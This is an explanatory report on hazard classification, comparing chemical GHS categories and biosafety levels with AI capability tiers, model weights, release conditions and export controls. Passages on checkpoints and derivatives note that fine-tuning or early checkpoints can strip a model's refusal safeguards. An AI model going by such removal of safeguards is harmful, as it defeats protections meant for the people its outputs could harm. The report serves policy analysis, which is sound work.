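# Hazard Classification for AI Models and Their Weights

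## What does a hazard classification do, and what would it sort in AI?

A hazard classification sorts things by their capacity to cause harm and attaches duties to each class. Four kinds matter here. The Globally Harmonized System (GHS), maintained by a United Nations committee, sorts chemicals by the kind and severity of harm they can do and specifies their labels and data sheets. Biosafety levels are four increasingly strict sets of practices, equipment and facilities for laboratories that work with biological agents. Export-control lists are legal lists of goods, software and know-how that may need a government licence before they leave a country. Capability tiers are levels that AI developers assign to their own models according to the dangerous things each model can do, with stronger safeguards at higher levels.

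Whether one standard classification could cover AI models became a practical question in 2026, partly because developers already guard and release their models according to their own tiers, which differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). States have also begun to control models directly. A US directive applied to two models from the developer Anthropic from 12 to 30 June (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026), and China has drafted controls with a wider reach (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

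### Hazard, exposure and risk

Concentrated sulphuric acid can burn skin just as badly whether it is sealed in a bottle or spilled across the floor. That capacity to burn is its hazard. The spill increases exposure, meaning the contact through which the hazard can do harm. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given both hazard and exposure, so it rises too. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) expresses this as hazard × exposure = risk. The formula is shorthand more than arithmetic, but it shows two ways to make the acid safer. A chemist can dilute it, which lowers the hazard, or keep the cap on and wear gloves, which lowers the exposure.

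According to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals*, data on a chemical's hazardous properties hold anywhere in the world, but exposure depends on local conditions such as working practices, waste management and even climate. Separating hazard from risk therefore lets manufacturers and users each assess what they know about. The manufacturer of the acid doesn't know who will use it, but can print what it does to skin on the label, and the user can then work out the risk from their own exposure. Much of the appeal of hazard classification for AI lies in this division of labour, since a developer knows similarly little about who will use its model. It is harder to say whether a model has any property as stable as the corrosiveness of acid.

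In workplace rules, exposure covers more than actual spills. The University of Florida's *Hazard Communication Definitions* (2025) defines it to include potential exposure, whether accidental or merely possible. A sealed bottle of a hazardous chemical therefore counts, and it carries a label before anyone drops it.

Medicines are an awkward case for hazard classification because people are exposed to them deliberately. The GHS does not normally require hazard labels when a patient takes a drug. By then a regulator has accepted the risk of a specific dose, and the leaflet in the box describes that risk instead of the intrinsic hazard of the ingredients. People also use AI models deliberately, so a label that gives only the hazard would leave out much of what a user needs to know.

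### A rule and a consequence

Every scheme of this kind has a rule that assigns a class and a consequence that follows from the class. Under the GHS, the classifier gathers the relevant data on a substance, identifies the hazards they indicate, and compares the data with agreed criteria to decide whether the substance is hazardous and to what degree. The consequence is a label and a safety data sheet. National law then turns this into legal duties. The US hazard communication rule, for example, requires manufacturers and importers to classify their chemicals, and requires employers to inform and train workers who may come into contact with them.

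The United Nations text harmonises the criteria for classifying hazards but leaves most decisions about managing risk, such as the maximum exposure a worker may receive, to national authorities. Two countries can therefore agree on how hazardous a solvent is and still set different limits on its use.

A scheme can also have the first part without much of the second. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, includes a "hazard taxonomy" for AI. The taxonomy sorts the content of a system's responses so that human graders apply the same standards to the same answers. Its creators did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm. It is a reasonable tool for grading answers, but nobody could use it to decide how to store a model file.

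*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme with both parts from the chip maker Nvidia. A preliminary assessment scores a model from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and the highest of these becomes its overall score. High-risk models face closer scrutiny, more oversight and tighter constraints on their development and operation. Nvidia also gives each individual "hazard" a score from 1 to 64, which goes up if the harm is more probable, more lasting, more sudden or less predictable. Chemists would call this a risk score, because it rises with probability. The difference matters because a hazard score could stay with a model wherever it goes, whereas a risk score is out of date as soon as somebody deploys the model in a new way.

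In the GHS, a hazard class is a kind of harm, such as flammability or acute toxicity by mouth, and a hazard category is a grade of severity within that class. The United Nations text warns against comparing categories across classes. A Category 1 flammable liquid and a Category 1 carcinogen are each at the top of their own scale, but this doesn't show which is worse. An AI scheme with separate scales for cyberattacks and biological weapons would need the same warning.

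Schemes that share this two-part structure differ in who does the sorting and on what evidence. The GHS lets the company that makes a chemical assign its category, and the company can rely on existing data. For health and environmental hazards, the criteria allow any test method that is scientifically sound and validated. Under the US directive of June 2026, by contrast, the government decided about two named products.

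New data can move a substance into another category under the same criteria. A change in the criteria can also move it, even if nobody has learned anything new about the substance. The GHS allows for changes to its criteria through a two-year cycle of revised editions, and UNECE's *Purpose, scope and application of the globally harmonized system* (2025) is a chapter of the edition that followed the 2023 one.

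### What there is to classify in AI

With chemicals the unit is fairly clear: a substance or a mixture. AI offers at least four candidates.

The most obvious thing to classify in AI is a model's weights. A modern AI model is a very large calculation with a fixed layout, called its architecture, and a great many adjustable numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the calculation gives useful results. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. The weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per number, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. People can compare weights to bottles and vials because somebody can store, copy, send or steal the file.

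A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints regularly, partly to avoid losing weeks of work when a machine fails, and each one is a working model. An early checkpoint may lack an ability that the finished model has. A checkpoint from just before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests may have nearly all of the finished model's knowledge but none of its tendency to refuse them. A hazard class based on tests of the finished model may therefore be too high or too low for its checkpoints.

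Derivatives are models that people make from other models by training the weights further on new data (fine-tuning), merging the weights of several models, compressing the weights, or training a new model on an old one's outputs. According to Özcan and colleagues, fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour at minimal cost and effort, even bypassing its built-in safeguards, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident. Derivatives and other variants are also numerous. Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. The GHS grew out of a similar problem. No authority could regulate every chemical individually, so the workable alternative was information that travels with the product.

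The fourth candidate is the AI system, meaning the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards and access rules. The same weights can run a chat window that only returns text or control a program that runs commands on a computer network, and these pose very different hazards. One cyber threshold from OpenAI, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, shows how easily the thing being classified can change. It first describes what "a tool-augmented model" can do without human help, then what "the model" can do from a high-level goal. Testers need to know which tools to attach before they can give a definite answer on either part.

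Chemical classification has a milder version of this difficulty. GHS classification is based mainly on intrinsic properties, but according to a footnote, pressure, temperature, or the flammability of a gas formed on contact with water must sometimes be considered too. A substance's class can therefore depend partly on its surroundings. This is a marginal exception for chemicals, but it may be the normal case for models, since people routinely connect them to other software.

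Training compute is a measurement, not a unit to classify. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, which makes it a convenient proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the property people care about. The number of weights is another proxy. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text generators in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, and they treat size as an imperfect but informative sign of capability.

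### How a model reaches its users

A model's release condition, meaning how others can access it, is the closest equivalent to the cap on the acid bottle. A developer can keep a model for internal use, open it to vetted users, offer it as a public service, or publish the weights.

Vetted and public services usually work through hosted access. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send requests through a website, an app or an API, which lets one program use another. The developer can filter what goes in and out, refuse particular customers and switch the model off. Anthropic switched off two of its models in June 2026, when the US directive barred all foreign nationals from them, including the company's own foreign employees. Xinhua reported that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Access returned after the controls ended.

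None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The files can circulate indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. Licence terms help only a little. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the developer's loss of control on publication, and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

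China's draft rules make the same distinction. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use a restricted model through websites, apps and APIs. The controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on servers overseas.

Anterola and colleagues put the release condition into an equation that closely resembles the chemists' formula. They start from the additional harm per year that they would expect from a model, E[H], if the public could reach it through an API. Under some other release condition r, the expected harm becomes

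E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

where s_r is a multiplier for exposure. It equals 1 for a public API, falls below 1 where the developer restricts access, and can exceed 1 for open weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s_r is 0.2 for vetted users and 3 for open weights. The same model would then do fifteen times as much expected harm in the second case as in the first. The paper presents the equation as a simplifying assumption, and its own values for s_r are illustrative guesses.

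The analogy is still somewhat strained. Open weights get a high multiplier partly because more people can reach them, which is ordinary exposure, but also because recipients can fine-tune the model and remove its safety layers, which changes the model itself. Opening a bottle of acid does not make the acid stronger, but publishing a model's weights may in effect make the model more hazardous. If so, hazard and exposure are not independent for AI in the way the chemical formula suggests, and a class that ignores the release condition could mislead.

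### Five questions for comparing schemes

Chemicals, microbes, missile parts and AI models have little in common as objects, but the schemes that sort them are comparable on five points.

1. **What property does the scheme measure?** A laboratory can test corrosiveness directly. The ability to help with a cyberattack is harder to pin down, and testers usually fall back on a proxy such as a benchmark score.
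2. **What unit does it classify?** For AI this could be the weights, a checkpoint, a derivative or a whole system, and a rule that suits one of these may be useless for another.
3. **Who classifies?** The maker knows the product best and also has the most to lose from a severe class. AI developers often rely on internal tests, which, as Anterola and colleagues note, makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.
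4. **What duty follows?** It may be as light as a label or as heavy as a ban on transfer. The heavier it is, the more a wrong class costs, and the stronger the temptation to argue for a lower one.
5. **How does the class change?** A scheme needs some way to respond to new evidence about an item, and some way to correct its own criteria. The US controls of June 2026 ended after the Commerce Department had reviewed the national security concerns, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported. A government can reverse a decision about a hosted model in that way within weeks. If a developer has already published the weights, a later and stricter class cannot bring back the copies.

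## How do chemical hazard categories work?

The GHS sets criteria for classifying chemicals but has no official list of classified chemicals. A classifier can look up how toxic a substance must be for Category 1, but not whether a particular solvent qualifies. The responsible committee's programme for 2025–2026 includes such a list only as a possibility to assess, according to García Couto's *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee work, updates (in general) and latest updates* (2025). The current edition is the eleventh revision, published on 12 September 2025, according to Trace One's *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*.

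### From a class to a label

Hazard classes fall into three groups. The Swiss technical university EPFL (2020) counts 17 physical classes, such as explosives. The health classes include acute toxicity, skin corrosion and carcinogenicity. The environmental classes cover harm to aquatic life and to the atmosphere. The atmospheric class covered only damage to the ozone layer until the eleventh revision added a category for substances that contribute to global warming. One substance can belong to several classes. Methanol, for instance, is both flammable and toxic.

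After choosing a category within a class, the classifier looks up the label elements that go with it. The more severe categories carry the signal word "Danger" and the milder ones "Warning". One of nine pictograms shows the type of hazard. A standard hazard statement describes the harm, and precautionary statements explain how to avoid it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives the example of a substance with an acute hazard to water life, whose label should read "very toxic to aquatic life" and advise the user to avoid releasing it into the environment.

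Professional users also get a safety data sheet, which has sixteen sections in a fixed order:

- Sections 1 to 3 identify the product, its hazards and its ingredients.
- Sections 4 to 6 cover first aid, firefighting and spills.
- Sections 7 and 8 deal with handling, storage, exposure limits and protective equipment.
- Sections 9 to 12 give the physical properties, stability, toxicology and ecological effects.
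- Sections 13 to 16 cover disposal, transport, regulation and anything else.

Because the order never changes, a firefighter can turn to Section 5 of any sheet from any supplier.

### Acute toxicity by mouth

Acute oral toxicity is the easiest class to follow from test to label. The key measurement is the LD50, which *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) defines as the dose expected to kill half the test animals when given once by mouth. Toxicologists express it in milligrams of substance per kilogram of body weight, and a lower number means a stronger poison. The person classifying the substance compares its LD50 with four cut-offs, or five in countries that use the mildest category.

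| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
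| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | none | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

A substance with an LD50 of 200 mg/kg therefore belongs in Category 3. The cut-offs are conventions, and nothing about rats makes 300 mg/kg a natural boundary. UNECE (2009) already used the same numbers, but the US Environmental Protection Agency uses cut-offs of 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg, so a substance with an LD50 of 400 mg/kg is in the fourth of five categories under the GHS and the second of four under the agency's scheme.

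The formal criteria use an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which is the LD50 where one exists and a substitute value where it doesn't. The ATE also lets classifiers make corrections when animal results are a poor guide to human toxicity. The standard example is methanol, whose LD50 in rats, around 5,000 mg/kg or more, would put it in the mildest category or none. People have died from about 300 mg/kg, so classifiers use the human figure and put methanol in Category 3.

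### Mixtures that nobody has tested

Most products are mixtures, and testing each one on animals would be slow, expensive and cruel. According to training material from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, a classifier assessing health and environmental hazards looks first for test data on the complete mixture, then for data on similar mixtures, and then for data on the ingredients.

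Bridging principles govern the second step. They are rules for carrying a result over from a tested mixture to an untested one:

- **Dilution.** If a manufacturer dilutes a tested mixture with something no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient, the new mixture can keep the old category.
- **Batches.** A tested batch can stand for other batches of the same product from the same manufacturer, unless there is reason to think that the composition has changed significantly.
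- **Concentration.** If a mixture is already in Category 1, a version with more of the toxic ingredients stays there without another test.
- **Interpolation.** If two tested mixtures with the same toxic ingredients share a category, a third whose concentrations lie between theirs gets that category too.
- **Substantially similar mixtures.** A manufacturer may swap one ingredient for another of equivalent toxicity, provided that the substitute doesn't affect the toxicity of the rest.
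- **Aerosols.** A spray can keep the category of the tested liquid if the propellant doesn't change its toxicity.

All of these rules rely on toxicity changing smoothly and predictably with composition. In chemistry it usually does, but not always, which is why the rules come with conditions.

If no similar mixture exists, the classifier turns to the ingredients and uses the additivity formula:

100 / ATEmix = Σ(Ci / ATEi)

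Here Ci is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture, and ATEi is its toxicity estimate. A dose of D mg/kg of the mixture contains D × Ci/100 of ingredient i, which is a fraction D × Ci/(100 × ATEi) of that ingredient's lethal dose. The formula is based on the assumption that these fractions add up, and that the mixture reaches its lethal dose when they total one. Setting the sum equal to one and solving for D gives the equation above.

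Suppose a product contains 10% of a substance with an ATE of 50 mg/kg in a non-toxic base. The base contributes nothing to the sum, so Σ(Ci/ATEi) = 10/50 = 0.2 and ATEmix = 100/0.2 = 500 mg/kg. The ingredient alone is in Category 2, but the product is in Category 4. Adding 20% of a second substance with an ATE of 400 mg/kg would raise the sum to 0.25 and lower ATEmix to 400 mg/kg, which is still in Category 4.

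Missing toxicity data can move a mixture into a more severe category. The EU's legal text, reproduced in ReachOnline's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic*, requires replacing the 100 in the formula with 100 minus the percentage of ingredients of unknown toxicity when they make up more than 10% of the mixture. If 45% of the example product were of unknown toxicity, its ATE would fall from 500 to 55/0.2 = 275 mg/kg, moving it into Category 3.

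Under the same text, a company that knows only an ingredient's category must use a fixed value near the toxic end of that category's range, or even below it. The values are 0.5, 5, 100 and 500 mg/kg for Categories 1 to 4. The ingredient in the example would count as 5 mg/kg instead of 50, which would put the product at 50 mg/kg, in Category 2. One missing number on a data sheet can therefore move the same liquid up two categories. This gives companies a good reason to obtain the number, and arguably improves data quality more than asking them to be thorough.

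### What follows from a category

The GHS leaves most handling duties to other laws. The EU implements it through the CLP (classification, labelling and packaging) regulation. *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2024) traces what happens to a substance under EU law once it meets the criteria for classification. CLP itself does not ban or restrict anything, and even the duty to supply a safety data sheet comes from a separate regulation, REACH.

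Of the 59 EU laws the search found, 20 attach duties to a CLP classification, and seven of these contain prohibitions. Carcinogens, mutagens and substances toxic to reproduction trigger duties in 19 of the 20 laws. Substances hazardous to aquatic life trigger them in eight. Some of these duties are narrow, such as a ban on using liquids in this class in joke articles or certain games. One classification can therefore serve the rules for toys, waste and pesticides, and whoever classifies the substance doesn't need to know which rules will apply.

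Countries can also adopt some GHS classes and categories as "building blocks" and leave others out. Slides from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2025) show that the EU is among those that omit Category 5 for acute toxicity. A substance with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg can thus carry a warning in one country and no acute toxicity label in the EU, although both follow the GHS and accept the same rat data. The European Commission counted 83 countries implementing the system in 2021. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) records a target for all governments to implement the GHS by 2030, but the accompanying draft resolution only invites them to take the necessary steps.

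### Should the category alone trigger a ban?

Under hazard-based regulation, authorities can restrict a substance because of its category alone. In risk-based regulation, they first estimate how much of the substance people or the environment will encounter in a particular use, and restrict it only if that amount is unsafe.

EU cosmetics law takes a hazard-based approach to carcinogens. Once the EU has officially classified a substance as a carcinogen, the law prohibits it as an ingredient, without requiring anyone to show that a particular shampoo would expose people to a harmful dose. The law allows exceptions, but companies have to make the case for them. Kättström and colleagues note that the ban depends on a harmonised classification, which the EU adopts for all companies after a scientific committee has given its opinion. A company's own classification does not trigger the ban.

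The chemical industry objects to the lack of an assessment for each substance. TKSD's *Revision Of EU CLP*, a page from the Turkish chemical manufacturers' association, argues that new hazard classes will automatically bring more restrictions and bans, affecting every supply chain that uses the chemicals. It also predicts "blacklisting", in which manufacturers drop a product to avoid having a hazard label in their range, even if its use isn't dangerous. The industry has a reasonable point about dose, because a substance can be hazardous in a drum and harmless in the trace amounts that reach a customer. A rule that treats the two alike will sometimes remove useful products for no gain in safety.

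The argument for hazard-based rules is strongest where exposure is hard to predict or reverse. The European Commission points to substances that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. Available methods cannot establish a safe concentration for them, and levels may stay high long after emissions stop. A risk assessment compares exposure with a safe level, so it is of little use for these substances.

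Assessing substances case by case is also slow. By the Commission's count, EU authorities working this way under REACH had confirmed only 67 substances since 2008 as hormone-disrupting or as belonging to certain persistent groups. ECHA estimated that at least 1,650 could have such properties. The estimate is very uncertain, but even a large error would leave many substances still to be assessed.

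The better approach seems to depend on the chemical. Risk assessment makes more sense for a solvent used in a few closed factories, where inspectors can measure exposure and tighten the rules later. The hazard-based approach is easier to defend for a persistent substance in thousands of consumer products, because the harm from a mistake may be permanent.

### How often do companies agree?

European companies classify most substances themselves and notify ECHA, which publishes the results in an inventory. In late 2021 the inventory covered about 206,000 substances, of which only about 4,500 had a harmonised classification. An annex to the European Commission's report analyses how often notifications for the same substance agree.

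Most substances (78%) had a single classification, and 22% had more than one. However, the 78% accounted for only 31% of the 751,436 notifications, an average of about 1.4 per substance, compared with nearly 12 for the others. More than half of the substances with a single classification must therefore have had only one notification, so their classifications are not evidence that notifiers agree.

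Disagreement looks much worse when measured by notification, since 69% of notifications concerned substances with diverging classifications. That figure probably overstates the disagreement, because a single notification can cover a group of companies, 44 on average, that have already agreed among themselves. When the analysts counted every company in a group separately, the diverging share fell to 23%. This lower figure isn't a clean measure of independent judgement either, because some of ECHA's submission tools suggest existing classifications to new notifiers.

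Two companies can correctly classify the same substance differently, because their products may have different impurities or physical forms, which can change the hazards. Other companies interpret the same study differently or rely on different data. In a 2017 survey that the Commission cites, 59% of companies using the inventory had seen several classifications for one substance, and the most common explanation was that companies had failed to agree. Nobody knows how many entries are wrong. Notifications are not routinely checked, and ECHA has no legal power to correct or delete even obvious errors.

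EU law requires companies to "make every effort" to agree on a classification. In 2015 ECHA contacted about 3,985 companies that had notified 97 substances and invited them to discuss their differences on an online platform. Fewer than 5% used it, and the number of classifications did not fall. ECHA later closed the platform. One reform proposal would make companies justify any classification milder than the most severe one in the inventory. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU, Slovenia pointed out that the inventory contains no supporting studies. A company could therefore have to argue against an entry without knowing the evidence for it.

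Inspections suggest that labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In an EU-wide project, 44% of the mixtures checked broke classification and labelling rules, according to ECHA's *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019). The figure may not hold for the whole market because inspectors chose products relevant to the project, according to ECHA's *Forum REF-6 Project Report* (2019).

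### How repeatable is the test?

Some disagreement would remain even if every company were diligent, because repeated animal tests of the same chemical can give different results. Karmaus and colleagues collected 7,574 results from rat studies of acute oral toxicity, covering 2,441 chemicals with at least two results each. On average, a second study put a chemical in the same category as the first about 60% of the time. For the GHS categories, the figures were 53% for Category 1, 49% for Category 2, 62% for Category 3, 66% for Category 4 and 75% for the least toxic group. Results for 969 of the chemicals, or 40%, fell into more than one GHS category.

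These figures are surprisingly poor for a test that so much labelling depends on, but most of the errors are small. In the same data, the second study gave the same category or an adjacent one at least 88% of the time, whatever the first result. The researchers put the margin of uncertainty around an LD50 at ±0.24 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.7 either way. An LD50 measured at 5 mg/kg could therefore be anywhere from 2.9 to 8.7 mg/kg, a range that crosses the boundary between Categories 1 and 2. In the earlier mixture example, the same margin on the toxic ingredient would give the product an ATE of roughly 290 to 870 mg/kg, the low end of which falls in Category 3.

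Results for a few chemicals varied far more. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50 values of 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which correspond to Categories 1 and 4. The team found no explanation in the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses. They concluded that the variation probably comes from the animals or from differences in how laboratories run the test.

Other tests have the same problem, often in the middle of the scale. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for several kinds of animal study. In one large analysis of eye irritation in rabbits, a repeat study confirmed the most severe category 73% of the time and a finding of no hazard 94% of the time, but it confirmed the mildest irritant category, which lies between them, only 16% of the time.

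### Why the scheme works for chemicals

The GHS works despite these complications partly because a chemical's identity is stable. A pure substance has the same molecular structure in every factory and keeps it when stored properly. When impurities or physical form change the hazard, a company can describe that variant and classify it separately.

A laboratory can also repeat the test. The repeat may put the chemical one category higher or lower, but laboratories follow standard test guidelines, and decades of results show how large the error is likely to be. If two manufacturers disagree about an LD50, a third laboratory can in principle run the experiment again.

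The dose scale may matter most. A milligram per kilogram means the same in every laboratory, so regulators can set different cut-offs and still use each other's data. The mixture formula also depends on this scale, because it compares each ingredient's dose with a lethal dose in the same unit. The formula cannot use category labels, so the EU has to convert them into numbers first.

The GHS categories for carcinogens mainly rank the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, not the dose needed to cause it. Expert bodies can disagree about how much evidence is enough, so they can classify the same chemical differently even when each follows its own rules correctly. According to *A modular strategy for the testing and assessment of non-genotoxic carcinogens*, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, tends to classify on the basis of one positive study and uses only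 published data, while the EU's committees weigh positive, borderline and negative results together and also see unpublished industry studies. Carcinogens may be a closer precedent than poisons for AI models, because there is no agreed unit of dose for a model's dangerous abilities.

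## How do biosafety levels work?

A scale of milligrams per kilogram doesn't suit microbes, because they multiply. A few inhaled bacteria can grow into a fatal infection, so diluting a sample may not make it safe. Biosafety specialists use two rankings. Risk groups sort organisms by the disease they can cause, and biosafety levels sort laboratories and working practices by how well they contain organisms. Both scales run from 1 to 4, which is probably why people confuse them. The University of Auckland warns its staff that the two correlate but are not the same. The difference also matters for AI, because Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for its capability tiers.

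### Risk groups

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defines four risk groups in its guidelines for work with genetically modified material. Training slides from the University of Oregon reproduce the definitions, which depend on how severe the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it.

| Risk group | Disease in people | Prevention or treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none in healthy adults | not needed | laboratory strain K-12 of *E. coli* |
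| 2 | rarely serious | often available | *Salmonella* |
| 3 | serious or lethal | may be available | the tuberculosis bacterium |
| 4 | likely to be serious or lethal | not usually available | Ebola virus |

St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* boils groups 2 to 4 down to "Don't Touch It!", "Don't Breathe It!" and "Don't Do It!".

Because treatment is part of the definition, a risk group isn't a pure measure of hazard in the chemists' sense. A new vaccine could justify moving a virus down a group even though the virus hasn't changed. Risk groups also depend on local conditions. Bickell points out in *Behind the Biohazard Sign* that some countries put the anthrax bacterium in group 2 and others in group 3, and that the people who assign risk groups consider factors such as whether a pathogen is already endemic. An AI model's class might change in the same way. For instance, the ability to find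 flaws in common software becomes less dangerous once defenders have patched most of them.

Under the NIH guidelines (2013), someone has to assess an organism missing from the US lists by its known and potential properties and its relationship to listed organisms, rather than placing it in group 1 by default. Britain gives its list more legal weight. *The Approved List of biological agents* (Health and Safety Executive, 2026) assigns named organisms to hazard groups for workplace safety regulations.

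### What each level adds

The biosafety levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), a manual that NIH publishes with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The current edition, the sixth, dates from 2020. Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more.

BSL-1 is for organisms that are not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. Staff wash their hands, never pipette by mouth, wipe down surfaces and decontaminate waste. They can work on an open bench without special containment equipment, and the room needs little more than a door and a sink.

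BSL-2 is for organisms that cause human disease, mainly through cuts, swallowing or splashes to the eyes and mouth. *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria*, based on the manual's fifth edition, lists three additions to BSL-1, which the sixth edition keeps. Staff have specific training with pathogens and work under experienced scientists. The laboratory restricts access during work. Staff use a biosafety cabinet or similar equipment for any work that might cause a splash or an aerosol (a mist of tiny droplets). A typical cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. BSL-2 laboratories also post biohazard signs and have access to an autoclave, which sterilises waste with pressurised steam.

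BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. According to Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria*, which follow an older edition of the manual, staff carry out all procedures with infectious material in cabinets or other containment devices, or wearing suitable protective clothing. BSL-3 also relies more on the building for containment than lower levels do. People enter through two sets of self-closing doors, air flows in from cleaner areas, and the ventilation doesn't recirculate it to other rooms.

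BSL-4 is designed to isolate the worker completely from the organism. Florida State University gives Marburg and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses as examples of BSL-4 organisms. Staff either use a Class III cabinet (a gas-tight box with gloves built into its wall) or wear a full-body suit with its own air supply. The laboratory is usually a separate building or a completely isolated zone with specialised ventilation. Workers in suits leave through a chemical shower.

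The NIH guidelines of April 2024 use the same four levels, with parallel sets for plants, animals and large-scale production. Although the four-level scale is well established, the guidelines also include an intermediate level, "BL3 Enhanced", for Risk Group 3 influenza viruses.

Most of these requirements describe things an inspector can see or measure, such as a second door or the direction of airflow, so checking that a room meets BSL-3 is probably easier than agreeing that a new virus belongs in Risk Group 3.

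### From an organism to a level

Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment rather than a property of an organism. The assessment starts with the organism's risk group, but the group doesn't determine the level by itself. For example, UTHealth's copy of the NIH guidelines states that scientists who insert modified genetic material into a Risk Group 2 organism will "usually" work at BSL-2.

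The sixth edition of BMBL sets out a six-step risk assessment, according to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022). The laboratory first identifies the hazards of the organism, such as how it spreads and how severe the disease is. It then identifies the hazards of the procedure, since spinning, shaking or concentrating a sample can create aerosols. Next, it chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions. A biosafety professional or other expert reviews the choice before work starts. The last two steps are to check that staff can work safely and to revisit the assessment regularly.

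The University of Illinois advises that underestimating a risk is more likely to result in harm, but warns that unnecessary safeguards add expense and may lead staff to bypass them. When information is insufficient, it recommends considering extra safeguards until better data are available.

The World Health Organization (WHO) points out that containment for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is completely different for rapid tests, PCR tests and virus isolation. A rapid test in a clinic involves one swab and little chance of creating an aerosol, so it needs no laboratory. A PCR test looks for the virus's genetic material. US laboratories typically handled these samples at BSL-2, and the chemicals that extract the genetic material usually inactivate the virus early on. Virus isolation means growing live virus in cells, which can produce far more of it than the original swab contained,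 so US laboratories did this at BSL-3.

Guidance also changed during the pandemic, without anyone having to reclassify the virus with each change. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) list six dated revisions between May and September of that year, including one to the wording on virus isolation.

Biosafety levels may suit AI systems better than chemical categories do, because the danger from a model depends on the tools connected to it, much as the danger from a virus depends on whether it is on a swab or in a flask of infected cells. However, a laboratory chooses its own procedures, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot control what other people do with it.

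### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

Many laboratories came to treat risk groups and biosafety levels as one scale, so they automatically assigned Risk Group 3 organisms to BSL-3 laboratories. The third edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* had already introduced a framework for risk assessment, and the fourth edition, published in 2020, went further and stopped equating the two scales. Like the GHS, the manual separates hazard from risk, so an organism's risk group alone doesn't determine how much containment a task needs.

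The fourth edition replaces the four levels with three groups of measures, which ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes in its *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. Every laboratory must meet the core requirements. If a risk assessment shows that these are not enough, the laboratory adds heightened control measures or, for the most dangerous work, maximum containment. It can choose the measures its work calls for instead of adopting a whole level.

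The WHO's main argument for the change is that a BSL-3 laboratory is expensive to build and run, and a country with little money may get more safety from good training and a few well-chosen pieces of equipment. A fixed level can also provide too little protection, because a hazardous procedure with a moderately dangerous organism may need more than the organism's risk group suggests.

The main argument for fixed levels is consistency. A funder, inspector or visiting scientist knows roughly what to expect from "BSL-3", but "heightened control measures" could mean different things in two neighbouring laboratories. Good risk assessment also takes expertise, which may be scarcest in the places where the WHO most wants to save money. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, a 2026 review of certification systems, argues for more global standardisation. Inconsistency seems most worrying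 where the people who assess the risk also pay for the containment, as AI developers that set their own tiers do.

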